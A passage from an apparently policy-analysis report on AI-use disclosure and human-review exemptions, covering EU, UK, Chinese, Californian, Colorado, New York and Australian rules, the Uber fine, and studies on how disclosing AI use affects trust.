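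The detector can't distinguish an article that an editor fully fact-checked from one that went straight from the model to the website, and readers can't either without a disclosure. Both kinds may be among the 100 articles, so these figures don't show that 95 of them misled anyone about human review.

#### Research papers

Disclosure is much more common in computer science, where many conferences ask for it. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. These are minimum figures for AI use, because some researchers may have used AI without disclosing it. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that some don't disclose because they have decided for themselves that their use was appropriate,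 or because they think everyone now uses AI.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists when disclosure was necessary. For every task, respondents thought it more necessary when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely than when the author supervised closely. They also wanted authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones did not include such an acceptance. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, uses for which respondents thought disclosure less necessary.

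Authors therefore tend to disclose what is least embarrassing. A deployer that can choose its own wording might similarly say that it uses AI "to support our recruiters" and leave out how many applications the recruiters read.

### The rules in December 2026

China has had the broadest rules since September 2025. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, all AI-generated text, audio, images and video must carry both a visible label and a metadata tag. There are penalties for removing a label and for labelling human work as AI-generated. A similar penalty for falsely stating that no human reviewed a decision would discourage cautious employers from putting that notice in every letter.

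Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to add machine-readable marks to what the systems produce. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. They must do the same for AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Deployers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to guidelines published on 20 July (European Commission, 2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The label must be visible when a person first sees the content, and a deployer can't hide it in the terms of use.

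The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply and offers a free "AI" icon in three versions. An early draft would have required deployers to distinguish between fully AI-generated and AI-assisted content, but the final code dropped that requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The icons can still show the difference, and in user tests people noticed and understood them better when they included a word such as "modified".

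By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the part of the code for deployers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had signed only the part for providers.

Article 50's rule on published text would not cover the letter a company sends to tell a candidate that an AI system turned them down. The Commission counts text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group can read it, and it excludes private correspondence. Its examples of text that needs no label include a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client. The rule does require a company to label an AI-written report on its website, unless someone reviewed it.

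### When human review removes the label

A deployer doesn't have to label its AI-generated text if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption makes human review valuable to a publisher even when the review finds no mistakes.

The Commission has tried to prevent nominal review from qualifying for the exemption. It defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. An editor who exercises control must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spell-check, a written editorial policy, a check by another AI system and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" do not qualify. If AI makes a substantive change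 after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

This is close to the definition of substantive review that the hiring manager failed to meet. It covers competence, authority and actual use. It doesn't mention time, but no one can check an article's facts in ten seconds.

#### What a publisher has to prove

The code is weak on evidence that review took place. Deployers who follow it have to identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise review, but Freshfields reports that the code expressly does not require them to record each review. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

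Suppose a reader complains that a news site's article on a new vaccine has no label. The site gives the regulator its editor's name and a description of its review process. Under the guidelines, someone must have examined this particular article, and having a review policy isn't enough. But the site doesn't have to keep a record of whether anyone did. An obvious error would suggest that no one had checked the article, though careful editors also miss errors.

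There are good reasons not to require a record of every review. A small newsroom would spend time on paperwork instead of checking facts, and someone who reviews in name only can tick a box marked "facts checked" as easily as one marked "approve". Publishing the name of whoever is responsible also gives readers someone to hold to account. Still, the code leaves a regulator with little evidence in exactly the cases that the guidelines try to exclude.

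#### Why a glance pays

An editor at a news site that publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a month would need 333 hours to check them at 20 minutes each, or about eight hours at 30 seconds each. Either way, the articles would appear without a label, and readers would see no difference. The site could also save the eight hours by labelling everything, so the 30-second check is worthwhile only if labels would hurt the site more than spending those hours.

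The experiments suggest that labels have a small but real downside. They lowered ratings of headlines by about 3% of the scale, as the previous section described. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to lost business. They showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a nearly identical AI image, with or without a label or credit, and offered them the publication's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, and neither the AI image nor the label made a significant difference.

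However, people who recognised the AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, while those who took it for a photograph were about 10 points more likely to. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Adena and colleagues asked about the image after people had decided whether to sign up. People who already disliked the publication may have been more willing to believe that it used AI. Still, a publisher could easily conclude from these figures that it is better if readers don't know.

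Even a slight fear of losing readers could justify spending eight hours a month, but careful review is much harder to justify on those grounds. The exemption will therefore lead to real review mainly where the publisher wanted it anyway, the text is short, or the publisher expects a regulator to look closely.

#### AI-written messages to patients

California applies the same idea to private messages. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

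The exemption makes sense when a doctor actually checks the draft, because the advice then has a doctor's judgement behind it. When a doctor with 40 drafts in the queue only skims, the patient loses more than a newspaper reader would, because the message lacks both the warning and the instructions for reaching someone who could correct it. A clinic has a modest reason to leave out the warning, since patients in the experiment by Cavalier and colleagues were slightly less satisfied with replies that named AI as the author.

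A clinic could at least keep the instructions in every message, because a patient may want to question even advice that a doctor has checked. The instructions don't suggest that anything is wrong with the advice.

#### Has the waiver encouraged nominal review?

The incentive is easier to demonstrate than its effect. The EU's exemption has applied for only four months, and finding few labels in European newspapers would not prove that editors were abusing it. Publishers may prefer not to mention AI anyway, since disclosure was rare in American newspapers in 2025 without any such exemption.

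A better test would be to compare the number of unlabelled AI articles with the time that editors spent on them. If a site claimed the exemption for 1,000 articles in a month and its only editor worked 160 hours, the editor had less than ten minutes for each, even with no other duties. A researcher could also compare the drafts with the published versions. Published errors that a quick search would have exposed would be good evidence of a lack of review, but unchanged drafts alone would not prove it, because some drafts need no changes.

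Lawmakers could remove the incentive to fake a review by keeping the label on reviewed content and letting publishers describe the review in it. A publisher would then write "AI wrote this article and our health editor checked the facts". The experiments on medical advice suggest that careful publishers might get little credit for their work, though the experiments on headlines were more encouraging. Waiving the label for reviewed content rewards review more reliably, but publishers can also get the waiver by pretending to review.

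### What people infer from a missing label

When only some AI content is labeled, people may assume that unlabeled content is genuine. Psychologists found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checks. Warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without warnings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six posts contained real photographs and six contained AI images. Some participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

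Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the increase for photographs was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference is real. If it is, much of the side effect was helpful, because people became more confident about events that had taken place.

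Even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit if a platform labels few of its AI images. A label lowers belief in the AI image it marks by 0.091. If it also raises belief in each unlabelled AI image by 0.019, the harm equals the benefit when the platform labels 17% of its AI images, or about one for every five it leaves unlabelled. If the increase is 0.011, the break-even point is 11%. Instagram's 14% in the March audit lies between the two. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the side effect stays the same when labels are rarer than in the experiment, and it probably shrinks.

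Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a more worrying side effect when they asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. People seem to have treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, though it described only where the image came from.

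A missing label doesn't always reassure people. In the British newsletter experiment, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, as did 46% of those who saw the unlabelled AI image. Crediting the photographer lowered the first figure only to 43%. These participants had seen no other labels, so they had no reason to read anything into the absence of one and had to guess. A scheme that labels only some AI-generated content may make people too confident in their guesses.

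### What carries over to decisions

A deployer can find out which outputs need a label much more easily than a platform can. Instagram has to work out how a stranger made a file that may have passed through several apps. An employer runs its own hiring process, so it can record whether the manager opened an application, for how long, and whether anything changed. It still has to check those records and decide what counts as review, but it doesn't need a detector or a watermark.

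Disclosure depends on deployers being willing to tell people, and the record on AI-generated content gives little reason to expect that without pressure. Newspapers knew how they had produced their articles but rarely told readers. Google and Meta were in the best position to recognise the output of their own tools but often failed to label it.

Outsiders will also find it harder to catch a dishonest employer. Indicator could prove that Instagram had missed a label because Indicator had made the image. Someone who sends an employer a test application will know whether the rejection came with a notice, but not whether a manager read the application.

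Gaps in labelling could do more harm with decisions than with images, because unreviewed decisions can be the majority. In the invented notice to a regulator, managers read 600 of 10,000 rejected applications. Suppose the employer sends the no-review notice to 90% of the other 9,400 candidates and misses 940. Then 1,540 candidates get a letter without a notice, and no one read the applications of 61% of them. A candidate who had heard about the notices but didn't get one would naturally assume that someone had read their application.

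The employer can prevent this by including either "A recruiter read your application before this decision" or "No one read your application before this decision" in every rejection letter. Similarly, in the research on fact-checks, adding a "verified" label to true headlines removed the false impression that unmarked headlines had passed a check. A rejection letter with neither sentence would be an obvious mistake that the candidate could ask about. The employer would also have to make a false statement to hide an unread application, whereas under a waiver it could just leave the notice out.

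## How laws that depend on human review have worked

The rule that lets a publisher drop the "AI" label once an editor has checked a text uses a design that data protection law adopted much earlier. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a person was meaningfully involved, the restrictions don't apply, and neither do several duties to explain the decision. A deployer therefore benefits from saying that a person was involved, and unless someone checks, it benefits as much from a false claim as from a true one.

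### What human involvement is worth to a deployer

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the article prohibits fully automating these decisions in principle, so deployers must comply even if no one complains. A deployer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The deployer must then provide safeguards, which normally include a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

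The deployer must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", and regulators have interpreted this strictly. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a Swedish fine on the payments company Klarna in 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data the company used in credit decisions, but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions in which a deployer's staff are meaningfully involved, but the deployer still has other duties. In 2021 Spain's regulator accepted that Caixabank employees used independent judgement when they set credit terms from customer profiles, so Article 22 did not apply. The regulator still fined the bank €6 million for not telling customers enough about the profiles and not obtaining valid consent.

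Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, says the prohibition gives deployers an incentive to design their systems so that people play a significant part. This can work well, since some deployers will hire reviewers and give them time to consider each case. But it is cheaper to have someone click to approve decisions without reviewing them, which is why European guidelines warn deployers against "fabricating human involvement".

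Regulators have sometimes acted on that warning before anyone was harmed. In 2021 a Portuguese university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that its professors would make the final decision. According to Mike, the regulator rejected this argument because the professors had no guidelines for interpreting the scores and so might routinely confirm them.

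Training, guidelines and records count in a deployer's favour. According to Shoosmiths, an Austrian court found that a process was not solely automated because of controls that included training advisers to assess cases independently, keeping records and discussing the results with the people concerned. But these controls mainly make review possible and don't ensure that it happens. The hiring manager with the red, amber and green scores had been trained to review every score and still rejected the red candidates at a glance.

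### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice applied Article 22 without asking how carefully the last person in the process had reviewed the case. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

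The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court also found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

The Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision because it played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score a mere preparatory step. SCHUFA therefore still has its duties even if a clerk at the bank clicks "refuse" after every low score.

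The ruling's meaning is less clear for an employer that runs its own screening tool. The court was concerned with cases involving three parties, and an employer that both scores and rejects candidates can't say that someone else has the explanation. Mike nevertheless reads the ruling as covering nominal review in general, and wants regulators to ask whether reviewers have a real opportunity to reach a different conclusion.

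The court's test has its own weakness, because it relies on how often the outcome follows the score. Suppose one bank reads every low-scoring application and approves 2% of them, while another approves 2% at random without reading any. Both refuse 98%, so both seem to rely on the score equally. The test removes the incentive to have someone click through decisions without reviewing them, but it may also give no credit for careful review.

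### The British choice

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and then replaced it under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. There are now four articles:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".
- Article 22B keeps the old kind of restriction for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.
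- Article 22C sets out the safeguards that a deployer must provide for any solely automated decision with significant effects.
- Article 22D lets ministers add detail, for example by specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

For most other data, a deployer can now automate a significant decision on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it provides the safeguards. It no longer needs one of the three narrow exceptions.

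Before the change, most employers in the ICO's recruitment study said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores and choose candidates themselves. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

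These employers may have believed what they said. If so, the problem is harder to solve than deliberate fraud, because a law that depends on human involvement also gives deployers a reason not to find out what their managers do. Some recruiters do know that no person reviews their rejections. In a survey cited by the ICO, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

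The ICO expressly lets employers choose between two options. They can make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision, including those about candidates with low scores, or they can accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards.

The second option is the closest official equivalent to the proposal that deployers disclose when no one reviewed a decision. An employer that chooses it can stop asking managers to click, but must explain each rejection and let the candidate respond to it, contest it and get a human review. Under the ICO's draft guidance, employers should name the factors behind the decision and say whether another company's data influenced it. They should also explain in the same message how to challenge the decision, and keep a record of how a person reviewed each challenge.

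The guidance lists things to include, but not a plain statement that no one read the application. Candidates could work this out from a letter that describes an automated decision, but it would be clearer if the employer said so.

#### Why an employer might still pretend

Shoosmiths expected the reform to remove the incentive to stay outside the rules, at least for public bodies. I think it only reduces the incentive, because meaningful human involvement still exempts a deployer from Article 22C.

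The earlier example of 9,400 unread rejections gives a rough idea of what an employer would still gain by pretending that a person had reviewed them. Clicking through the rejections without reading them takes 26 hours. If the employer automates openly and 5% of candidates ask for a human reading, those readings take 78 hours at ten minutes each. Pretending therefore saves 52 hours, or £1,300 if an hour of a manager's time costs £25. If the fine were £100,000, an employer would expect to lose money by pretending if it thought the chance of being caught was more than 1.3%. If 21% of candidates asked for a reading, pretending would save about £7,600, and that threshold would rise to 7.6%.

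These sums leave out the cost of writing explanations, and an employer might fear that candidates who learn why they were rejected will sue. Still, automating the decision openly costs a British employer fairly little. In the EU, an employer can't lawfully automate the decision unless an exception applies.

### The fine on Uber

For that reason, a deployer in the EU that discloses an unreviewed decision may be admitting that it broke the law, which can lead to a large fine. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over the automatic suspensions of 2018 to 2022. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that this is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

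The case began in 2020, when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaints had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

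In the latest decision, the authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the EDPB's summary, Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also says that few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, as well as deactivations in other years or for other reasons.

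In the CNIL's words, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it didn't have to decide how much review would have been enough. An earlier case against Uber gives some reason to think that another platform couldn't avoid a similar fine just by having an employee click before each suspension. Mike cites a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal as applying the principle that a reviewer without the means to reach a different conclusion is equivalent to no reviewer. But a regulator needs much more evidence to show that a click involved no real review than to show that no one clicked.

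Telling the drivers that no one had reviewed their suspensions would have addressed part of the complaint about information, but it would not have made the suspensions lawful. Uber would still have had to qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards. Under the UK's new rules, a company in the same position could probably suspend drivers automatically if it explained each decision and had someone review it on request.

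### New York's missing audits

New York City tried to regulate automated hiring through public disclosure. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and give candidates certain notices, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different races and genders. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

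New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't mention meaningful human review, but an employer can still fall outside it by using human judgement. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose managers consider the score along with everything else can therefore decide, without anyone's approval, that the law doesn't apply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether they are covered as "unfettered", and reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in the law's first six months.

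Nineteen is a very low number for New York, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that publishes nothing may use no tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring a law that applies to it. A job applicant who finds no notice can't tell which of these is true.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection couldn't easily tell either, because it depended on the disclosures it was supposed to enforce. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited its enforcement in December 2025. According to his newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

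The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were only potential because determining whether the law applies requires knowing how the employer uses its tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller also criticised the department's handling of complaints and called its enforcement "ineffective".

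The numbers are therefore low for at least two reasons. Some employers ignore the law, and others have lawfully decided that their managers' judgement keeps them out of scope. More inspectors would catch the first group but could do little about the second. Even a published audit reveals little about human review, because the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole process, including the managers.

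### Newer rules in Colorado, California and Australia

Several newer laws define their scope differently. The table compares what a deployer gains under each law if people believe a human reviewed the decision.

| Law | What it covers | What a claim of human review changes | What the deployer must disclose or provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Lifts the prohibition and the extra duties | A legal exception, the logic involved and a way to contest |
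| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | Lifts the extra duties | An explanation of the decision, and human intervention on request |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring tools that outweigh other factors | Can take the tool out of scope | A yearly bias audit and notices |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision out of scope | Notices, including the role of any reviewer who falls short of the test |
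| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissals based mainly on an automated system | Fulfils the main duty | Human corroboration and a notice to the worker |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Decisions that an automated output materially influences | Nothing, if the output still mattered | The tool's role in each adverse decision, and human review on request |
| Australia, amended Privacy Act | Significant decisions that a computer program makes or substantially helps to make | The category in which the deployer lists the decision | The kinds of decisions and personal data involved, in a privacy policy |

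#### Colorado

Colorado's law applies to automated tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance, housing, health care, education or public benefits. The governor signed it in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

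Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The red score would meet this definition whether the manager read the application, glanced at it or never opened it, so the employer gains nothing by having the manager click.

The deployer must give notice beforehand that it uses such a tool, and can do so with a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to correct inaccurate data and request meaningful human review.

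Colorado's definition of that review is unusually strict. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with thousands of rejected candidates will probably argue that reviewing them all would cost too much.

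The law also doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An employer could replace its colours with written summaries and say that a manager decides. A summary that leaves out a candidate's best experience can do as much damage as a red score, and regulators would have to argue over whether it contains an inference. The law also exempts tools for preventing fraud and covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship. Both exclusions would probably apply to a case like Uber's, in which self-employed drivers were suspended for suspected fraud.

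The attorney general, who alone enforces the law, has to write the detailed rules by the start date. The draft rules of 6 October included a presumption of material influence. This reverses New York's arrangement, because an employer that wants to be outside the law has to show that the output didn't matter, instead of deciding that for itself. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute and to give companies at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had said that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise isn't binding.

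#### California

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different". Like Article 22, the California regulations depend on whether a human really takes part. A business must describe any reviewer who falls short of the state's three-part test. This produces a useful disclosure when the business admits its review is weak, but a business that claims to pass the test avoids making one.

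SB 947, which California's governor signed in September 2026, instead requires human corroboration when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Involving a person therefore doesn't remove the employer's duty. But an employer can appear to fulfil that duty with a signature. It could also say that the system was only one consideration among many, which would put the decision outside the law. Even so, a dismissed worker is better placed than a rejected job candidate to notice a review that wasn't substantive, because the worker knows what happened and can ask what evidence the reviewer looked at.

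#### Australia

Australia's disclosure duty is due to start on 10 December 2026. An organisation will have to say in its privacy policy if it uses personal information in a computer program that makes decisions with significant effects, or that does something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The policy must separately list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds they contribute to.

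An employer with a nominal approval step could put its rejections on the second list, which would overstate how much a human was involved. But it would still have to list them, so it would gain little by pretending. The notice is also much weaker than a British or Colorado one because it describes kinds of decisions rather than a particular person's case, comes in a document that few people read, and gives no new right to have a human reconsider the decision.

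### Which triggers reward pretence

When a legal duty ends once a human is involved, deployers have the most reason to claim human review falsely if the duty is burdensome and the claim is hard to check. The EU's Article 22 imposes the most burdensome duty, a prohibition. The UK has made it much easier to comply without claiming human review, which probably does more to discourage false claims than another warning against rubber-stamping. California's privacy regulations also base their duties on whether a human was involved, so their success will depend on how often someone tests a business's claim about its reviewers.

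Where the duty depends on how much the tool influenced the decision, as in New York and Colorado, deployers have a reason to understate that influence instead. New York lets employers judge the influence themselves and covers only tools with a large influence. Colorado's threshold is lower, and a presumption would make it harder to claim that a score had no influence. The exemption for summaries is where deployers are most likely to pretend again that a human did the review, because it also depends on a human reading what the tool produced.

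Deployers have the least to gain from pretending that a human reviewed a decision if their legal duty depends on facts that others can establish, such as that the deployer bought a scoring tool and rejected someone. The rejected person knows about the rejection, and the developer's records can show the purchase. Colorado's law comes closest to this approach, though a regulator still has to link the tool to the decision.

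This approach removes an incentive for real review. Article 22 gives employers a reason to review decisions, as well as a reason to claim falsely that they do, while a Colorado employer that reads every application must send the same kinds of notices as one that reads none. Some employers may stop reading applications if doing so no longer reduces what the law requires of them. The required description of the tool's role could restore part of the incentive. An employer that reads applications could write, "The tool scored your answers, and a recruiter read your full application before seeing the score." The law lets the attorney general set standards for these descriptions. If those standards also required employers to state what a person had examined, an employer that read nothing could no longer write only that it uses the tool "to support our recruiters".

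## Whether deployers would disclose honestly and how to check them

A rule that requires employers to disclose what a person examined works only if they tell the truth. They have a reason not to, because people tend to think less of anyone who admits to handing work to AI.

### What it costs to admit it

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic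 designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

This disclosure penalty, the loss of trust or business that follows an admission of using AI, also affects careful users. Trust fell even when the researchers tried softer wordings, including a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output. An employer that reads every application and discloses that it uses AI may therefore lose goodwill that a silent competitor keeps.

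Disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, according to research published in OBHDP (2025). A law requiring disclosure might still help honest employers, because their competitors would have to disclose too and candidates would have fewer employers who don't disclose to prefer over them.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI. They suggest that disclosure may therefore be the better policy, but that depends on how likely exposure is. If disclosure lowers trust by 20 units and exposure lowers it by 30, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure exceeds two-thirds. Few employers are that likely to be exposed when a manager hasn't read a file.

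*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by the same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, comes closer to decisions about people. In it, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter trusted the director 0.46 standard deviations less. With so few participants, the true effect could be from about 0.05 to 0.87.

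In the same paper, 130 people considered an acquaintance in human resources who said she used ChatGPT to screen and shortlist applicants, and 76 of them thought this socially inappropriate. One objected that the software would screen out many candidates before they reached her. The red candidates in the hiring example would have the same complaint.

Schilke and Reimann think disclosure draws attention to a departure from normal practice, which makes people doubt the discloser's commitment and sincerity. If so, the penalty may shrink as AI becomes routine. It may shrink more slowly for unreviewed decisions, because a candidate can get used to software and still resent that no one read the application. None of these experiments tested this.

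Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always provoke a negative reaction. In the small experiment by Prajod and colleagues, one-line disclosures on news articles did not reduce trust, and Lucau and colleagues cite advertising research that found both positive and negative effects. MediaCat UK, a trade publication, describes an analysis of eight studies in which disclosing AI in advertisements cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines.

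Even AI systems that judge research papers can penalise honest disclosure. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not mark papers down for disclosing AI assistance. Some marked a paper down when it said that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when it said that AI had done all the work. Authors who face such reviewers gain by exaggerating their own role.

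Academic authors also rarely disclose AI use when the duty to do so is weakly enforced. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed AI use. Many authors presumably had nothing to disclose, but even if only one in ten papers involved AI, just 1% of those disclosed it. Disclosure rates are much higher at computer science conferences, which suggests that the way a venue asks strongly affects whether authors disclose.

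### What people can infer from silence

An economic argument dating to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom implies that deployers need not be forced to disclose. Suppose five employers read 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and none of the applications they reject, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, candidates assume the average, 50%. The first employer therefore gains by proving that it reads them all. The average among the remaining four is then 37.5%, so the employer at 75% gains by disclosing too. The same reasoning leads the next two to disclose, until only the employer that reads none is silent and candidates can infer its figure from its silence.

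Economists call this unravelling. In this example, careful employers say that someone read the application, and when an employer doesn't say so, the candidate infers that no one did.

The argument fails if claims can't be checked, because the employer that reads nothing can also announce 100%. It also needs disclosure to be cheap. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition. If *x* is the sender's quality, *c* is the cost of disclosing it and *P* is the value that others place on a silent sender, then

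*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

In words, people value a silent sender at the average quality of those for whom disclosure isn't worth its cost. Suppose that employers read anywhere from 0% to 100% of their rejected applications, spread evenly across that range, and that having to prove the figure is as bad for an employer as a 10-point drop in the percentage candidates believe it reads. The equation then gives *P* = 10%, so candidates assume that a silent employer reads 10%, and employers that read less than 20% stay silent.

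Employers that review few applications can hide behind other employers' ignorance more easily than behind the cost of disclosure. Suppose disclosure is free, but a quarter of employers don't know what share of applications their managers read and can't prove that they don't know. Candidates can't tell these employers from ones that are hiding something. Under the same even spread, every informed employer that reads less than a third of its applications then stays silent, and candidates assume it reads a third. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study seem to have been mistaken about their own review, so ignorance is a widely available excuse unless employers have a duty to measure review.

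Some organisations volunteer bad news. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found many negative surprises, which a model with one fixed cost of disclosure would rule out. They attribute these to costs that vary between companies in ways outsiders can't see, with some companies even benefiting from disclosure. An employer that expects a lawsuit might also prefer to admit early that no one reviewed its decisions.

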